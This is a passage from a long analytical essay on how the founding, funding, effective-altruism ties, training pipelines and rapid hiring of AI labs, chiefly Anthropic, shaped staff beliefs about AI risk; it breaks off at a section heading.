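A simpler version of the argument has become better known. kouteiheika, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quotes a later statement in which Anthropic calls its existence a "calculated bet" that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic already held this premise in 2023, when it wrote that it might prefer the transition to take centuries but had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". *The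 Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) still calls the transition "inevitable".

Altman had made nearly the same argument to Elon Musk in May 2015, except that the people not to be trusted were at Google rather than OpenAI. Each new lab also makes it truer that AI is coming regardless, because it adds a competitor, and the next group of worried researchers will be even surer of it.

Anthropic acknowledged this risk more openly than Altman had. It wrote that it must avoid speeding up the spread of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave careful researchers with models far behind the frontier. It said it generally did not publish research that made models more capable. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to Singh, the founders feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November,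 and by March 2023 Anthropic was offering Claude to customers. Its stated reason was that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

People disagree about how much restraint Anthropic had promised. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy and an early investor, came away from talks with Amodei believing that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. So did Gwern Branwen, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022 and understood that the company would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by its own account did advance the frontier. Nobody has published a written promise from 2021 or 2022, so it is hard to say whether Amodei broke his word, changed his mind or was misunderstood.

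Andy Matuschak, a designer and researcher who posts his working notes online, found the 2023 essay unpersuasive because it does not discuss incentives. He points out that the founders, funders and employees all stand to gain if Anthropic goes faster, so the claim that they will hold back needs a long defence. He also asks why other laboratories should pay attention to safety research that Anthropic publishes. Anthropic did write in the essay that it thought its picture of rapid progress was more likely right than wrong, "but perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development". It did not say whether that bias would come from socialisation or incentives.

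The incentives matter most in the case that Anthropic calls pessimistic, in which nobody can control a system much more intelligent than people. The company says its role would then be to collect the evidence, warn of the danger and help stop the development of dangerous AI. To do this, it would have to recognise from its own experiments that its business should not continue, and critics have asked what result would convince it of that.

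### The 2022 memo

In a 2022 internal memo, Amodei wrote that, judging by the current path of AI development, there was "a 20 to 30 percent chance" that AGI would lead to "the destruction or permanent stunting of humanity". He added that truly capable AI "seems more powerful/dangerous than nuclear weapons", a comparison Musk had made on Twitter eight years earlier. The Washington Post found the memo in court records and reported it in November 2026, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces the passage.

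The wording almost exactly matches the standard definition of existential risk, a term that comes from Nick Bostrom and the effective altruists. Amodei evidently expected his staff to understand it.

The memo is good evidence that Amodei was not exaggerating the danger to impress the public, because the public did not see it for four years. It is weaker evidence against the incentive explanation in general, since many of his employees had joined because they feared AI, and a chief executive who wants to keep such people has a reason to tell them that he fears it too. The Washington Post says Amodei leads the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Memos like this one could also have passed his estimate on to employees who had none.

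His public estimates have stayed close to it. In a podcast in October 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10% to 25%. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported that when an interviewer asked him in September 2025 for the probability that AI destroys humanity, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". The three questions differ, so small changes between the answers don't show that his view changed. But the estimate hardly moved while Anthropic went from having an unreleased model to being one of the world's leading AI companies. Good and bad news about safety may have cancelled out, or the number may reflect a general attitude that no single experiment would change much, as Shane Legg's date for AGI seems to have done.

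Anyone who believes such a figure needs to think that his company lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk without Anthropic is 25% and that Anthropic's research removes a tenth of the risk. The company still does net harm if the competition it adds raises the risk, before the research reduces it, above about 28%, because nine-tenths of 28% is slightly more than 25%. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who agree about the danger can reach opposite conclusions about working at Anthropic.

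### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn, who had been an early investor in DeepMind with a small stake, led Anthropic's first funding round. The round, announced in May 2021, raised $124 million from investors including Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then one of the largest donors in effective altruism, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

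People who were already donating to reduce the risk from AI led Anthropic's first two funding rounds. Peter Thiel had backed DeepMind mostly because it was a contrarian investment. OpenAI's first large donor was Musk, and Open Philanthropy didn't fund it until more than a year after its launch. Anthropic is the only one of the three labs whose early money came mainly through the community that feared AGI. Anthropic's early investors could still expect a profit, and those who kept their shares made an enormous one.

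### Who the first employees were

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many also came from effective altruism. She gives no count, and nobody else appears to have published one, so "most" is the judgement of people who know the company. It is also unclear who counts as part of the AI safety community. Presumably it would include a researcher who worked on safety at OpenAI because they found the problem interesting.

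Two of the founders, Amodei and Olah, were working on AI safety almost five years before they started Anthropic. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016 with the two of them as lead authors while they were at Google, describes how learning systems might cause accidents. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't include avoiding damage to vases. The paper deals with accidents in general and contains little about extinction.

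Mann published a blog post in 2019 called "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Amodei, Clark and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in its first year, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign and Askell the 67th. The pledge began as a promise to help the world's poorest people, so signing this early is better evidence of concern about poverty than about AI. It shows that Amodei and Askell were close to effective altruism before the movement took up AI as a leading cause, but not what either then thought about AGI.

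Anthropic's hiring reinforced its founders' beliefs. Former employees told the Washington Post that candidates for every kind of job, including back-office work, went through a "culture interview".

The founders came to believe in scaling largely through exposure to experiments at Baidu and OpenAI. Their concern about safety was older, at least for Amodei and Olah. GPT-3 seems to have made that concern urgent by leading them to expect AGI sooner. The founders then chose one another because they held both beliefs.

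### Ivan Vendrov's account

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) is the fullest insider account of the company's early days, covering October 2022 to May 2023. Vendrov warns that he wrote very little down at the time, that the dialogue is paraphrased, and that he has changed some personal details. He had a junior job, remembers emotional moments best, and does not claim to describe Anthropic in general.

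Vendrov almost went to OpenAI, which had offered him a two-month contract on its governance team. He had told one of Anthropic's co-founders that governments would act on AI far too late. The co-founder answered that serious people in Washington were watching closely and that they trusted him. In retrospect, Vendrov writes, that was when he decided to join Anthropic. He was choosing between two labs and already had firm opinions about how to make AI go well, so he is an example of self-selection. But he chose Anthropic because he sensed that its people had influence, not because of any argument about the technology.

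A recruiter then asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. He said yes, though he was not sure whether the job depended on his answer. If it did, the question was a strict form of screening, because candidates had to give something up to pass. Even if it did not, the question might have discouraged somebody who wanted to get rich from joining. When he started, about forty people worked on two floors of what he calls a rather ugly office building in San Francisco's financial district.

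One day at lunch somebody said, "We're all here because we're worried about x-risk." One of Vendrov's teammates disagreed and said some of them were there because they thought the technology was really cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the subject changed.

The second half of this story shows that people at Anthropic disagreed even when the company was small enough for most of them to know each other, although people often repeat the first half as proof that everyone there believed the same thing. The second half also suggests that worry was the expected view, because the room went quiet when a colleague spoke up with a different one. A few silences like that could teach new staff which opinions to keep to themselves, and an outsider would then overestimate how much they agreed.

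Money was a sensitive subject too. After the company brought in a sushi chef for an evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that it set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Yet by November Vendrov was losing enthusiasm, partly because the company was pursuing products he considered boring, such as automated customer support. The revenue would help the company raise money to train bigger models, which would allow more research. This follows directly from the founding argument, since a laboratory needs money to stay at the frontier, but it differs from the research project that OpenAI had described two years earlier.

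Vendrov doubted that Anthropic's approach to alignment would work on much more capable systems. But he found his colleagues brilliant and the company's leaders responsive to criticism, and he could not win the arguments, so he told himself to be more open-minded and "swallowed" his doubts. His colleagues may have had better arguments, but an outsider cannot distinguish that from socialisation, and he seems unsure himself which it was.

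### The equity pledges

All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to Transformer. Vendrov remembers the pledge as two-thirds of their equity, so either the founders later raised the figure or he has misremembered it. Transformer put each pledge at roughly $5.4 billion and all seven at $37.8 billion, based on Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February 2026 and a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company. Anthropic's market value was about $1 trillion by late November.

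The pledges weaken the incentive explanation but don't rule it out. A founder who gives away four-fifths of his fortune has less reason to talk himself into a convenient belief, but he still keeps more than a billion dollars and has other things to gain, including influence over a technology the founders consider more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The pledge can even make the convenient belief more tempting, because someone who means to spend the money on saving lives can tell himself that every extra billion does good. It is also not yet clear how much the founders will give, or when.

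### The dispute over ties to effective altruism

In 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" on it, did not identify with the term and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told the magazine she had met effective altruists at the company, "but it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

Critics, many of them effective altruists themselves, called this evasive. They pointed out that Daniela Amodei's husband is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and had himself joined Anthropic that January (Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher from Open Philanthropy, came later). Askell's former husband is William MacAskill, one of the movement's originators. The critics put together a list of other ties, and people who thought the criticism unfair answered several of them:

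| Tie that critics cite | Reply or limitation |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and Askell were among the first to sign the Giving What We Can pledge | They signed more than ten years earlier, and some early signatories have since turned away from the movement |
| Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried were early investors | The Wired article itself mentioned early investors' links to the movement |
| Three trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had ties to effective altruist organisations | One of them, Kanika Bahl, worked in global health before the movement existed |
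| The co-founders pledged most of their equity to charity | Plenty of rich people who are not effective altruists give to charity |
| The company's first stated value is to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run" | Someone could hold this aim without ever having heard of the movement |

The trust matters most. According to the Form S-1, its trustees generally have the authority to elect a majority of the board and have no financial interest in the company. In 2025 the trustees included Zach Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. GiveWell had long supported Bahl's charity, Evidence Action.

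Some critics also cited the 2017 wedding website of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, which said that both were excited about effective altruism. Others thought it unkind to use a wedding website against anyone. The website does make her remark about not being an expert on effective altruism hard to take at face value, though her statement that she no longer identifies with the term may well be true. People's opinions change in eight years, and the movement changed a great deal after Bankman-Fried's fraud damaged its reputation, which also gave the company a reason to distance itself.

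One Anthropic employee, who identifies as an effective altruist and knows many colleagues who do, found the quotations misleading on their own but thought the critics uncharitable. The employee considered Anthropic far closer to effective altruism than almost any other large company, but far less close than the movement's own organisations. This seems about right. Anthropic is not an effective altruist organisation, and its later staff included thousands of people with no known connection to the movement. But Askell's remark, read alone, would mislead someone new to the subject about who founded the company, who funded it and who worked there in its first two years.

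The only recent figure is for registrations at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered, three of them recruiters, according to Transformer, whose main funder is the former Open Philanthropy. That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. It was a tiny share of Anthropic's staff, who numbered more than 5,000 by November, but most people who sympathise with a movement don't go to its conferences.

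Amodei has also distanced himself from some of the people who share his fear. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. He says some of the least sensible people became prominent in 2023 and 2024 and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. However, an Anthropic investor quoted by 凤凰网 thinks Amodei is more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

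## From effective altruism and rationalism into the labs: advice, grants and training

Ivan Vendrov chose Anthropic after talking to one of its co-founders. Few job-seekers could arrange such a conversation, but effective altruists and rationalists have also built organisations that give people without those contacts a route into the labs. A student can now read about AI risk on a forum, get free career advice, live on a grant while retraining, and do research under a mentor who works at a lab. Some of the courses and research programmes have figures on where their participants went, but there seems to be no public count of how many people reached Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic through the forums, career advice, grants or student groups.

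### Forums, advice and grants

LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum are open to anyone interested enough to read long posts, and some readers are deeply affected by them. In an alumni survey by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, one person called the programme the most significant event of their life "besides reading the sequences", Yudkowsky's long series of essays on LessWrong.

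Reading groups later grew into a formal course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, which the non-profit BlueDot Impact now runs. *Field Building Analysis*, a wiki page, cites a study in which 37% of BlueDot's 2022 participants went on to work full-time in AI safety, counting all employers. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said applications to BlueDot were growing by about 370% a year, a rate he thought couldn't last.

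80,000 Hours, named after the number of hours in a working life, has advised effective altruists on their careers since 2011. It publishes articles and a podcast, gives free one-to-one advice and runs a job board that lists openings at the labs. In its 2023 guide to working at a lab, 80,000 Hours said that a suitable candidate has an "excellent understanding of the risks posed by future AI systems". But the job board doesn't check for this, and anyone can click through to an application without reading the guide. 80,000 Hours later made AI its main focus, which it described as "taking a bet" that might not pay off.

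Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. Its 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat. It also funds individuals through scholarships and grants to independent researchers. Applicants have to persuade a grantmaker that their project would reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so they need to believe in the danger or argue as if they did. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably give out more than $30 million in the first year, enough to pay dozens or hundreds of people.

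Coefficient Giving has also tried to measure what such projects achieve by surveying several hundred people working in AI safety. Over 60% named a specific project of this kind as one of the most important factors in their choice of path, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of the foundation's staff cites its survey work as evidence that past projects had "large and predictable effects" on people now in the field. The survey is good evidence that the projects mattered to those people, but it can't show how often such projects work, because the sample didn't include people who took a course and then went into another field. It also doesn't separate people whom a project persuaded from people who were already worried and learned from it where to apply.

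### Student groups and camps

Kidd himself organised a student effective altruism group at the University of Queensland from 2017 to 2021, while studying for a doctorate in physics. He then moved into AI safety, taking the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and joining the pilot of MATS, which he now helps to run. Kairos, an organisation that grew out of the Centre for Effective Altruism, now provides most of the support for university AI safety groups.

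Some programmes take people before they start university. Chris Clay attended one of these, the selective Non-Trivial Fellowship, and expected to move on to the next stage fairly easily, but then spent six months applying to other fellowships without success. In *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers* (2025), Clay argues that nearly all the entry programmes look for research talent, although leaders in the field say they need managers and policy experts more. Clay adds that people who have been through a research programme find it easier to show employers their "value alignment", meaning that they share the employer's aims. If so, the programmes give people a credential for their beliefs as well as their skills.

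### MATS

MATS matches people who want to do AI safety research with experienced mentors, many of whom work at the three labs, for about three months in Berkeley or London. About five people took part in the pilot in the winter of 2021–22, and the organisers found them through nominations from the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. Once it opened applications, the programme described its ideal applicant as someone who knew as much as a graduate of that course, had done technical research and was strongly motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks.

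MATS has since grown and become harder to get into. Kidd once put its acceptance rate at about 15%. In summer 2026 it made offers to about 120 of roughly 2,200 applicants, or about 5%. MATS now runs three programmes a year and welcomes researchers who have never worked in machine learning.

Its scoring no longer measures belief directly, at least for applicants to its largest research track. MATS published the formula for its summer 2026 intake:

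Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Applicants also describe their motivation, but the formula doesn't score it separately. MATS multiplies the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the mentors' projects, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. If two applicants each earn 80 out of 100 for research, the one with directly relevant experience gets 40 points towards the total and the one with distant experience gets 24. Most people with directly relevant experience have presumably already chosen to work on AI safety, so the formula indirectly favours people who share the field's beliefs.

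In early to mid 2024, MATS asked everyone from its first four programmes what they were doing, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were employed or interning in work on alignment or control (methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they have bad goals), 29% were doing alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) was working on making AI more capable. MATS did not count lab staff separately, so the results don't show how many alumni had joined the labs, but it said that people on the labs' safety teams had generally listed themselves as employed in alignment or control. MATS later listed three alumni in capabilities work, including two who had answered too late for the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, though one of them also worked on alignment.

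The latest headline figure is that 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. Kidd applied it to all 446 people who had completed the programme by January 2026, but in a call for applications, MATS applies it only to those who finished before 2025. Kidd also said some of the 80% are independent researchers living on grants.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It warns that successful and enthusiastic alumni were the most likely to answer. Its analysis has a column for frontier labs, but the figures can't be accurate placement rates. In one cohort, MATS counts all 18 respondents as being at a frontier lab and 94% of them as being at an AI safety organisation, so the two categories must overlap heavily or contain errors.

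Still, the programme could account for only a small share of Anthropic's staff. Even if all 446 had gone there, they would make up less than 9% of its more than 5,000 employees. They could make up a far larger share of its much smaller safety teams.

### The labs' own fellowships

Anthropic's fellowship is the one programme with a clear figure for how many participants a single lab hired. Anthropic announced it as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. By the second half of 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 200 fellows had taken part since early 2025, and that over 35% of those from past cohorts had joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. A company knows whom it has hired, so this figure doesn't depend on who answers a survey. If all 200 had finished, 35% would be about 70 people, or a little over 1% of Anthropic's staff.

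Fellows spend four months on a research project with a mentor from the company. They don't need a doctorate or machine-learning experience, but an advertisement from Anthropic describes suitable applicants as "motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026), a careers notice from the University of Southern California, lists an interest in that mission beside the ability to program in Python. The notice covers five tracks, including one on the performance of machine-learning systems, where a belief in catastrophic risk is not obviously relevant to the work. Kidd thought that Anthropic accepted about 2% of applicants, so it can choose people who have both the skill and the belief, though some applicants may profess the belief only to get in.

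In 2023, 80,000 Hours also mentioned internships at Google DeepMind and a residency at OpenAI as ways into the labs. Neither company seems to have published a comparable figure.

### From a first reading to a job

On a typical route, a computer science student might read *Superintelligence* with a university group, follow the arguments on LessWrong and take the BlueDot course. The student might then do a small research project, put it online and apply to MATS. About three-quarters of those admitted stay on for at least six more months, and the best-placed leave with a published paper and a reference from a well-known researcher.

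The figures below follow the summer 2026 intake as far as possible. The estimate of later jobs assumes that this intake will do as well as alumni who finished before 2025.

| Step | People | Why people drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Read about AI risk | Unknown | Not convinced, or not interested in a career in it |
| Take an introductory course | Unknown | Lack of time, or no suitable next step |
| Apply to MATS | About 2,200 | An automated screen and scores for skill |
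| Apply to particular mentors | About 600 | Mentors prefer other applicants |
| Receive an offer | About 120 | A few decline or change direction |
| Work in AI safety later | About 96 (estimate) | No job or grant, or other plans |
| Work at a frontier lab | Unknown | Rejection by the lab, or a preference for other employers |

Getting from MATS to a lab is hard too. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that interviews at the top companies can take three to six months. He said that employers have the money to hire but find most candidates not good enough, partly because they want new hires who can soon manage others.

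Almost every step on this route comes before the person has worked inside a lab, and most steps, such as taking an evening course on preventing an AI catastrophe, would put off someone who found the danger absurd. So nearly all those who reach a lab this way held some version of the belief before they saw an unreleased model. For MATS alumni who went on to a lab, LessWrong posts often provide dated evidence of the belief. Of the alumni surveyed in 2024, 45% had published a post there on alignment during or since the programme.

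Recent recruits may have become worried because of evidence they saw before entering a lab, as a student might after a week with a chatbot in 2024. Anyone has been able to talk to a strong model since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the surge of interest in such models. ChatGPT can't explain why the early arrivals were worried, though GPT-3 may have influenced some of them.

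Money has also become a better reason to follow the route, although 30% of the alumni surveyed in 2024 said they would have taken part in MATS without any stipend, which suggests commitment. By January 2026, Kidd thought that a junior engineer on a lab's safety team might earn around $350,000 a year, while a research scientist at the non-profit FAR AI earned perhaps $100,000 to $170,000. People who set out in 2018 could hardly have expected such salaries, so a stated fear of AI is better evidence of what they think than it is for people who set out now.

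A training programme can also persuade people. MATS alumni valued their mentors and especially one another, with 82% calling their peers the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. One said that the best thing about it was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", and another called learning about the field "an osmosis process". A third alumnus said they would probably have been less committed to AI safety without the friends they made there. The programme seems to have strengthened these alumni's existing interest rather than converted sceptics, but the survey didn't ask what they believed when they arrived. Because this socialisation happens before the job begins, a lab that questioned recruits on their first day would count the resulting beliefs as ones they had brought with them.

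### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

The best-known academic study of the AI safety community is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examine four areas of its work: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions.

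Ahmed and colleagues mainly argue that community-building and research reinforce each other. The forums that recruit newcomers also publish research, and the community's funders pay for both. In time, moral convictions and factual claims become hard to separate, and members carry both into companies, universities and governments. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a reading group, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and then realises that the community behind those choices is also shaping how companies and politicians think about AI.

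The study helps explain how the channels connect, and Kidd supports part of its account when he tells job-seekers that they need references from people the field trusts. But Ahmed and colleagues did not count how many people follow the path they describe or how many employees at any lab came that way. They also chose not to examine other communities in depth, such as the "AI ethics" researchers who stress present-day harms. Other academic fields also have student societies, prizes and powerful funders, so it is hard to say how unusual AI safety is without a comparison.

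Some people in the field accept much of the criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to describe the risk of a "monoculture", in which everyone reasons the same way, and proposes a code of conduct in response. The code would require researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so that outsiders could check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers avoided academia's drawbacks but may have lost some of its strengths. On LessWrong, one reader of the study's abstract and introduction mostly complained that the main point was hard to find, which is a fair criticism of the writing but doesn't address the argument.

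### Should worried people work at a lab?

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours reviewed whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to jobs that also make AI more capable. Its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". It had put the question to 22 well-informed people, chosen partly because their views differed. Eleven answered, anonymously, and they disagreed. Their answers show what the arguments are, but the group was too small and deliberately varied to show how common each view is.

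The review argued for joining on the grounds that a careful lab at the frontier might be crucial to preventing a catastrophe. Safety researchers, policy staff and security engineers could reduce the risk directly, and other employees could become part of the company's "conscience". The main argument against joining was that advances in capabilities leave the world less time to prepare, so 80,000 Hours thought work that broadly advanced them was probably harmful. It advised people to avoid jobs such as fundraising and making large training runs more efficient, unless they felt very confident that the lab was a force for good.

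Some of the experts consulted for the review also warned that people should always assume their surroundings will affect them, and that they might come to care less about safety only because their colleagues cared less. The review advised staff to keep seeing people who share their values and to be financially ready to leave. It also said that anyone unusually sensitive to incentives or social pressure should probably not work at a lab. If readers follow this advice, the labs will get recruits whose beliefs are unusually hard to change, and those beliefs will be even weaker evidence of what the work has taught them.

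80,000 Hours revised *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) in May 2024 because events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about these companies. Its overall view was still that whether to work at one is a complicated question.

Some critics thought the answer was simpler. One reader of the original review imagined that a physicist had just calculated a 10% chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere, and asked whether anyone should then take a job on the Manhattan Project. One of the review's authors replied that the comparison fails because a careful AI project, unlike a bomb project, might greatly reduce the danger, though this was the very point in dispute.

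Remmelt Ellen went further in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, arguing that even safety researchers do harm at AGI labs. He thinks they can't keep up with the growing complexity of the systems, and that their techniques help companies build better products. He also argues that competition can lead managers to move them to other work, and that their presence makes the company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealists and lobby politicians.

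Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours in 2023 that its job board described jobs in areas such as product engineering and IT support as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. The organisation removed one of the listings he objected to. It kept most of the others because it thinks a job at a lab can be the best next step for some readers, even if it has nothing to do with safety.

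A commenter on Ellen's post made the strongest case for joining. If a worried person turns down a job, the commenter argued, someone less worried will take it and do the work about as well. People in an organisation tend to converge in their beliefs, so each refusal leaves the lab a little less careful. The commenter even defended taking capabilities jobs, because colleagues can easily dismiss a safety researcher who talks about extinction but may listen to an ordinary engineer. Ellen would rather have less talented people join, and wants the community to withdraw its approval publicly.

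Much of this disagreement depends on how easily a lab can replace someone who refuses to work there. If replacements are easy to find, refusing changes who does the work but doesn't slow it down. Kidd describes employers struggling to fill safety jobs, which suggests that good people are scarce, at least in that part of a lab. Refusing would then make a difference, but the first effect might be less safety research.

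### Carlsmith and Karnofsky

Joe Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 and published his reasons before he started. He had worked full-time at the foundation since 2019, on a team that investigated what one early summary called "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Years before any lab employed him, he had put his fears about AI on record in long reports on whether AI systems would seek power and whether they might deceive their makers.

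In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that the technology had a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might cause this or play an important part in it. He thought that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He added that a wiser and better-coordinated world would not allow any of the companies now trying to build it to do so.

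He joined anyway, mainly to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how it should behave. He thought his background in philosophy suited him well to this work, and he also wanted to see firsthand a process he had been writing about from a distance. He thought Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a frontier company can share evidence of danger and support regulation in ways that outsiders can't. He wasn't sure of this, but he thought the right person could do good even at a company that does harm overall, and he named safety researchers at Anthropic as examples.

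Carlsmith addressed the main objections. On freedom of speech, he had agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his work there. He acknowledged that too many of the people who worry about AI already work at Anthropic, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet" on joining them. He admitted that colleagues might change his views, and felt lucky to have published most of them first. In answer to a reader, he said he would accept shares in the company for now, though they would give him a financial reason to oppose slowing down. He wanted them partly so that he could give money away and partly for his own security.

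Carlsmith wrote down his beliefs before he joined, so readers will be able to compare them with what he writes afterwards. Any change could come from new evidence as well as from the influence of his new colleagues, and he said that he did not want to rule out learning something that brought his views closer to theirs.

Holden Karnofsky had made the same move in January 2025, though Anthropic did not announce it. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he was a member of the technical staff under Jared Kaplan, working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He did not need the courses or fellowships, since he had run the foundation that paid for many of them and had long known both Amodeis. Like Carlsmith, he had already published his view of AI, in his "Most Important Century"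 essays. Selection can explain why both men were worried about AI before they joined Anthropic, but Karnofsky's family ties make him a poor guide to how the company hires anyone else.

### Who stays away

Some of the people most afraid of AI won't work at a lab, so recruits from these communities may be less worried on average than the communities they come from. As an example with invented figures, suppose a community has 1,000 members, of whom 200 put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, 500 put it at 25% and 300 put it at 5%. The average estimate is 32%. If 1% of the most pessimistic group and 10% of everyone else join a lab, the lab gets 82 recruits with an average estimate of 19%. Nobody has changed their mind, but an outsider who compared the two averages might conclude that working at the lab had calmed people down.

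The same recruits could still be far more worried than other machine-learning researchers. So selection can make a lab's staff seem alarmed to the public but complacent to the people they used to argue with on LessWrong.

There is little direct evidence for this effect. Before he started work at Anthropic, Carlsmith had the impression that he was substantially more worried than its typical leader or employee about misalignment, meaning AI systems with goals their makers didn't intend. But the company has also hired many people with no connection to effective altruism, who could lower the average level of worry even without this effect.

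Carlsmith is also a counterexample. He joined despite a very bleak view, so fear alone doesn't seem to keep people out. Among people who put the risk at 30%, those who think research inside a lab can lower it have a reason to apply, while those who think only a halt would help have a reason to campaign instead, as Ellen does. Yoshua Bengio's call in October 2026 for safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs could extend the effect to people already inside. Records of declined job offers and the reasons for them would show how strong the effect is, but no lab seems to have published any.

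## Mass hiring, screening and departures, 2023 to 2026

Ivan Vendrov recalls that Anthropic had about forty employees in late 2022. It had 5,300 when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770, in a year that must be 2023. Vendrov's figure is well below Pasricha's 85, perhaps because he misremembered or counted only the people in the office. Google DeepMind started out larger. Its internal AGI community had about 600 members in 2023, roughly a quarter of the staff, which implies a total of about 2,400.

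The only 2026 figures that cover all three labs come from LinkedIn. Andrew Trask looked them up on 28 July, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted them in his blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to early 2023 | 40 to 85 | 375 | – |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | 770 | About 2,400 (inferred) |
| July 2026, LinkedIn | 5,567 | 10,473 | 10,219 |
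| November 2026 | 5,300 | – | – |

The LinkedIn figures are probably too high, because anyone can list a company as their employer. The July figure for Anthropic is larger than the one Fore gives for November, even though Anthropic kept hiring in the four months between.

After growth on this scale, the early staff have little effect on the average opinion. Even if all 300 people who worked at Anthropic in late 2023 had stayed, they would have made up less than 6% of the company by November 2026. Suppose, using invented figures, that 270 of those 300 shared the founders' view of the danger and that none of them left. If 20% of the 5,000 later recruits also share it, believers make up 24% of the staff, and if 60% do, 62%. The early staff account for about five percentage points in both cases, and later recruits account for the rest.

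Keeping the share of believers that high takes strong screening. If only a fifth of applicants hold the founders' view, a lab that wants 60% of its recruits to hold it must accept believers at six times the rate of everyone else.

If all 770 of OpenAI's employees from late 2023 had stayed, they would make up about 7% of its LinkedIn total for 2026. At Google DeepMind, the earlier staff would make up a larger share, nearer a quarter. But Google also moved existing teams into DeepMind in 2024, and the people on those teams had originally applied to work at a search company.

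Early staff still have disproportionate influence because many of them now run teams. In September 2026, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). This may be because the most worried people joined first and then rose through the ranks, or because senior staff see more of what unreleased models can do.

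### What newer staff came for

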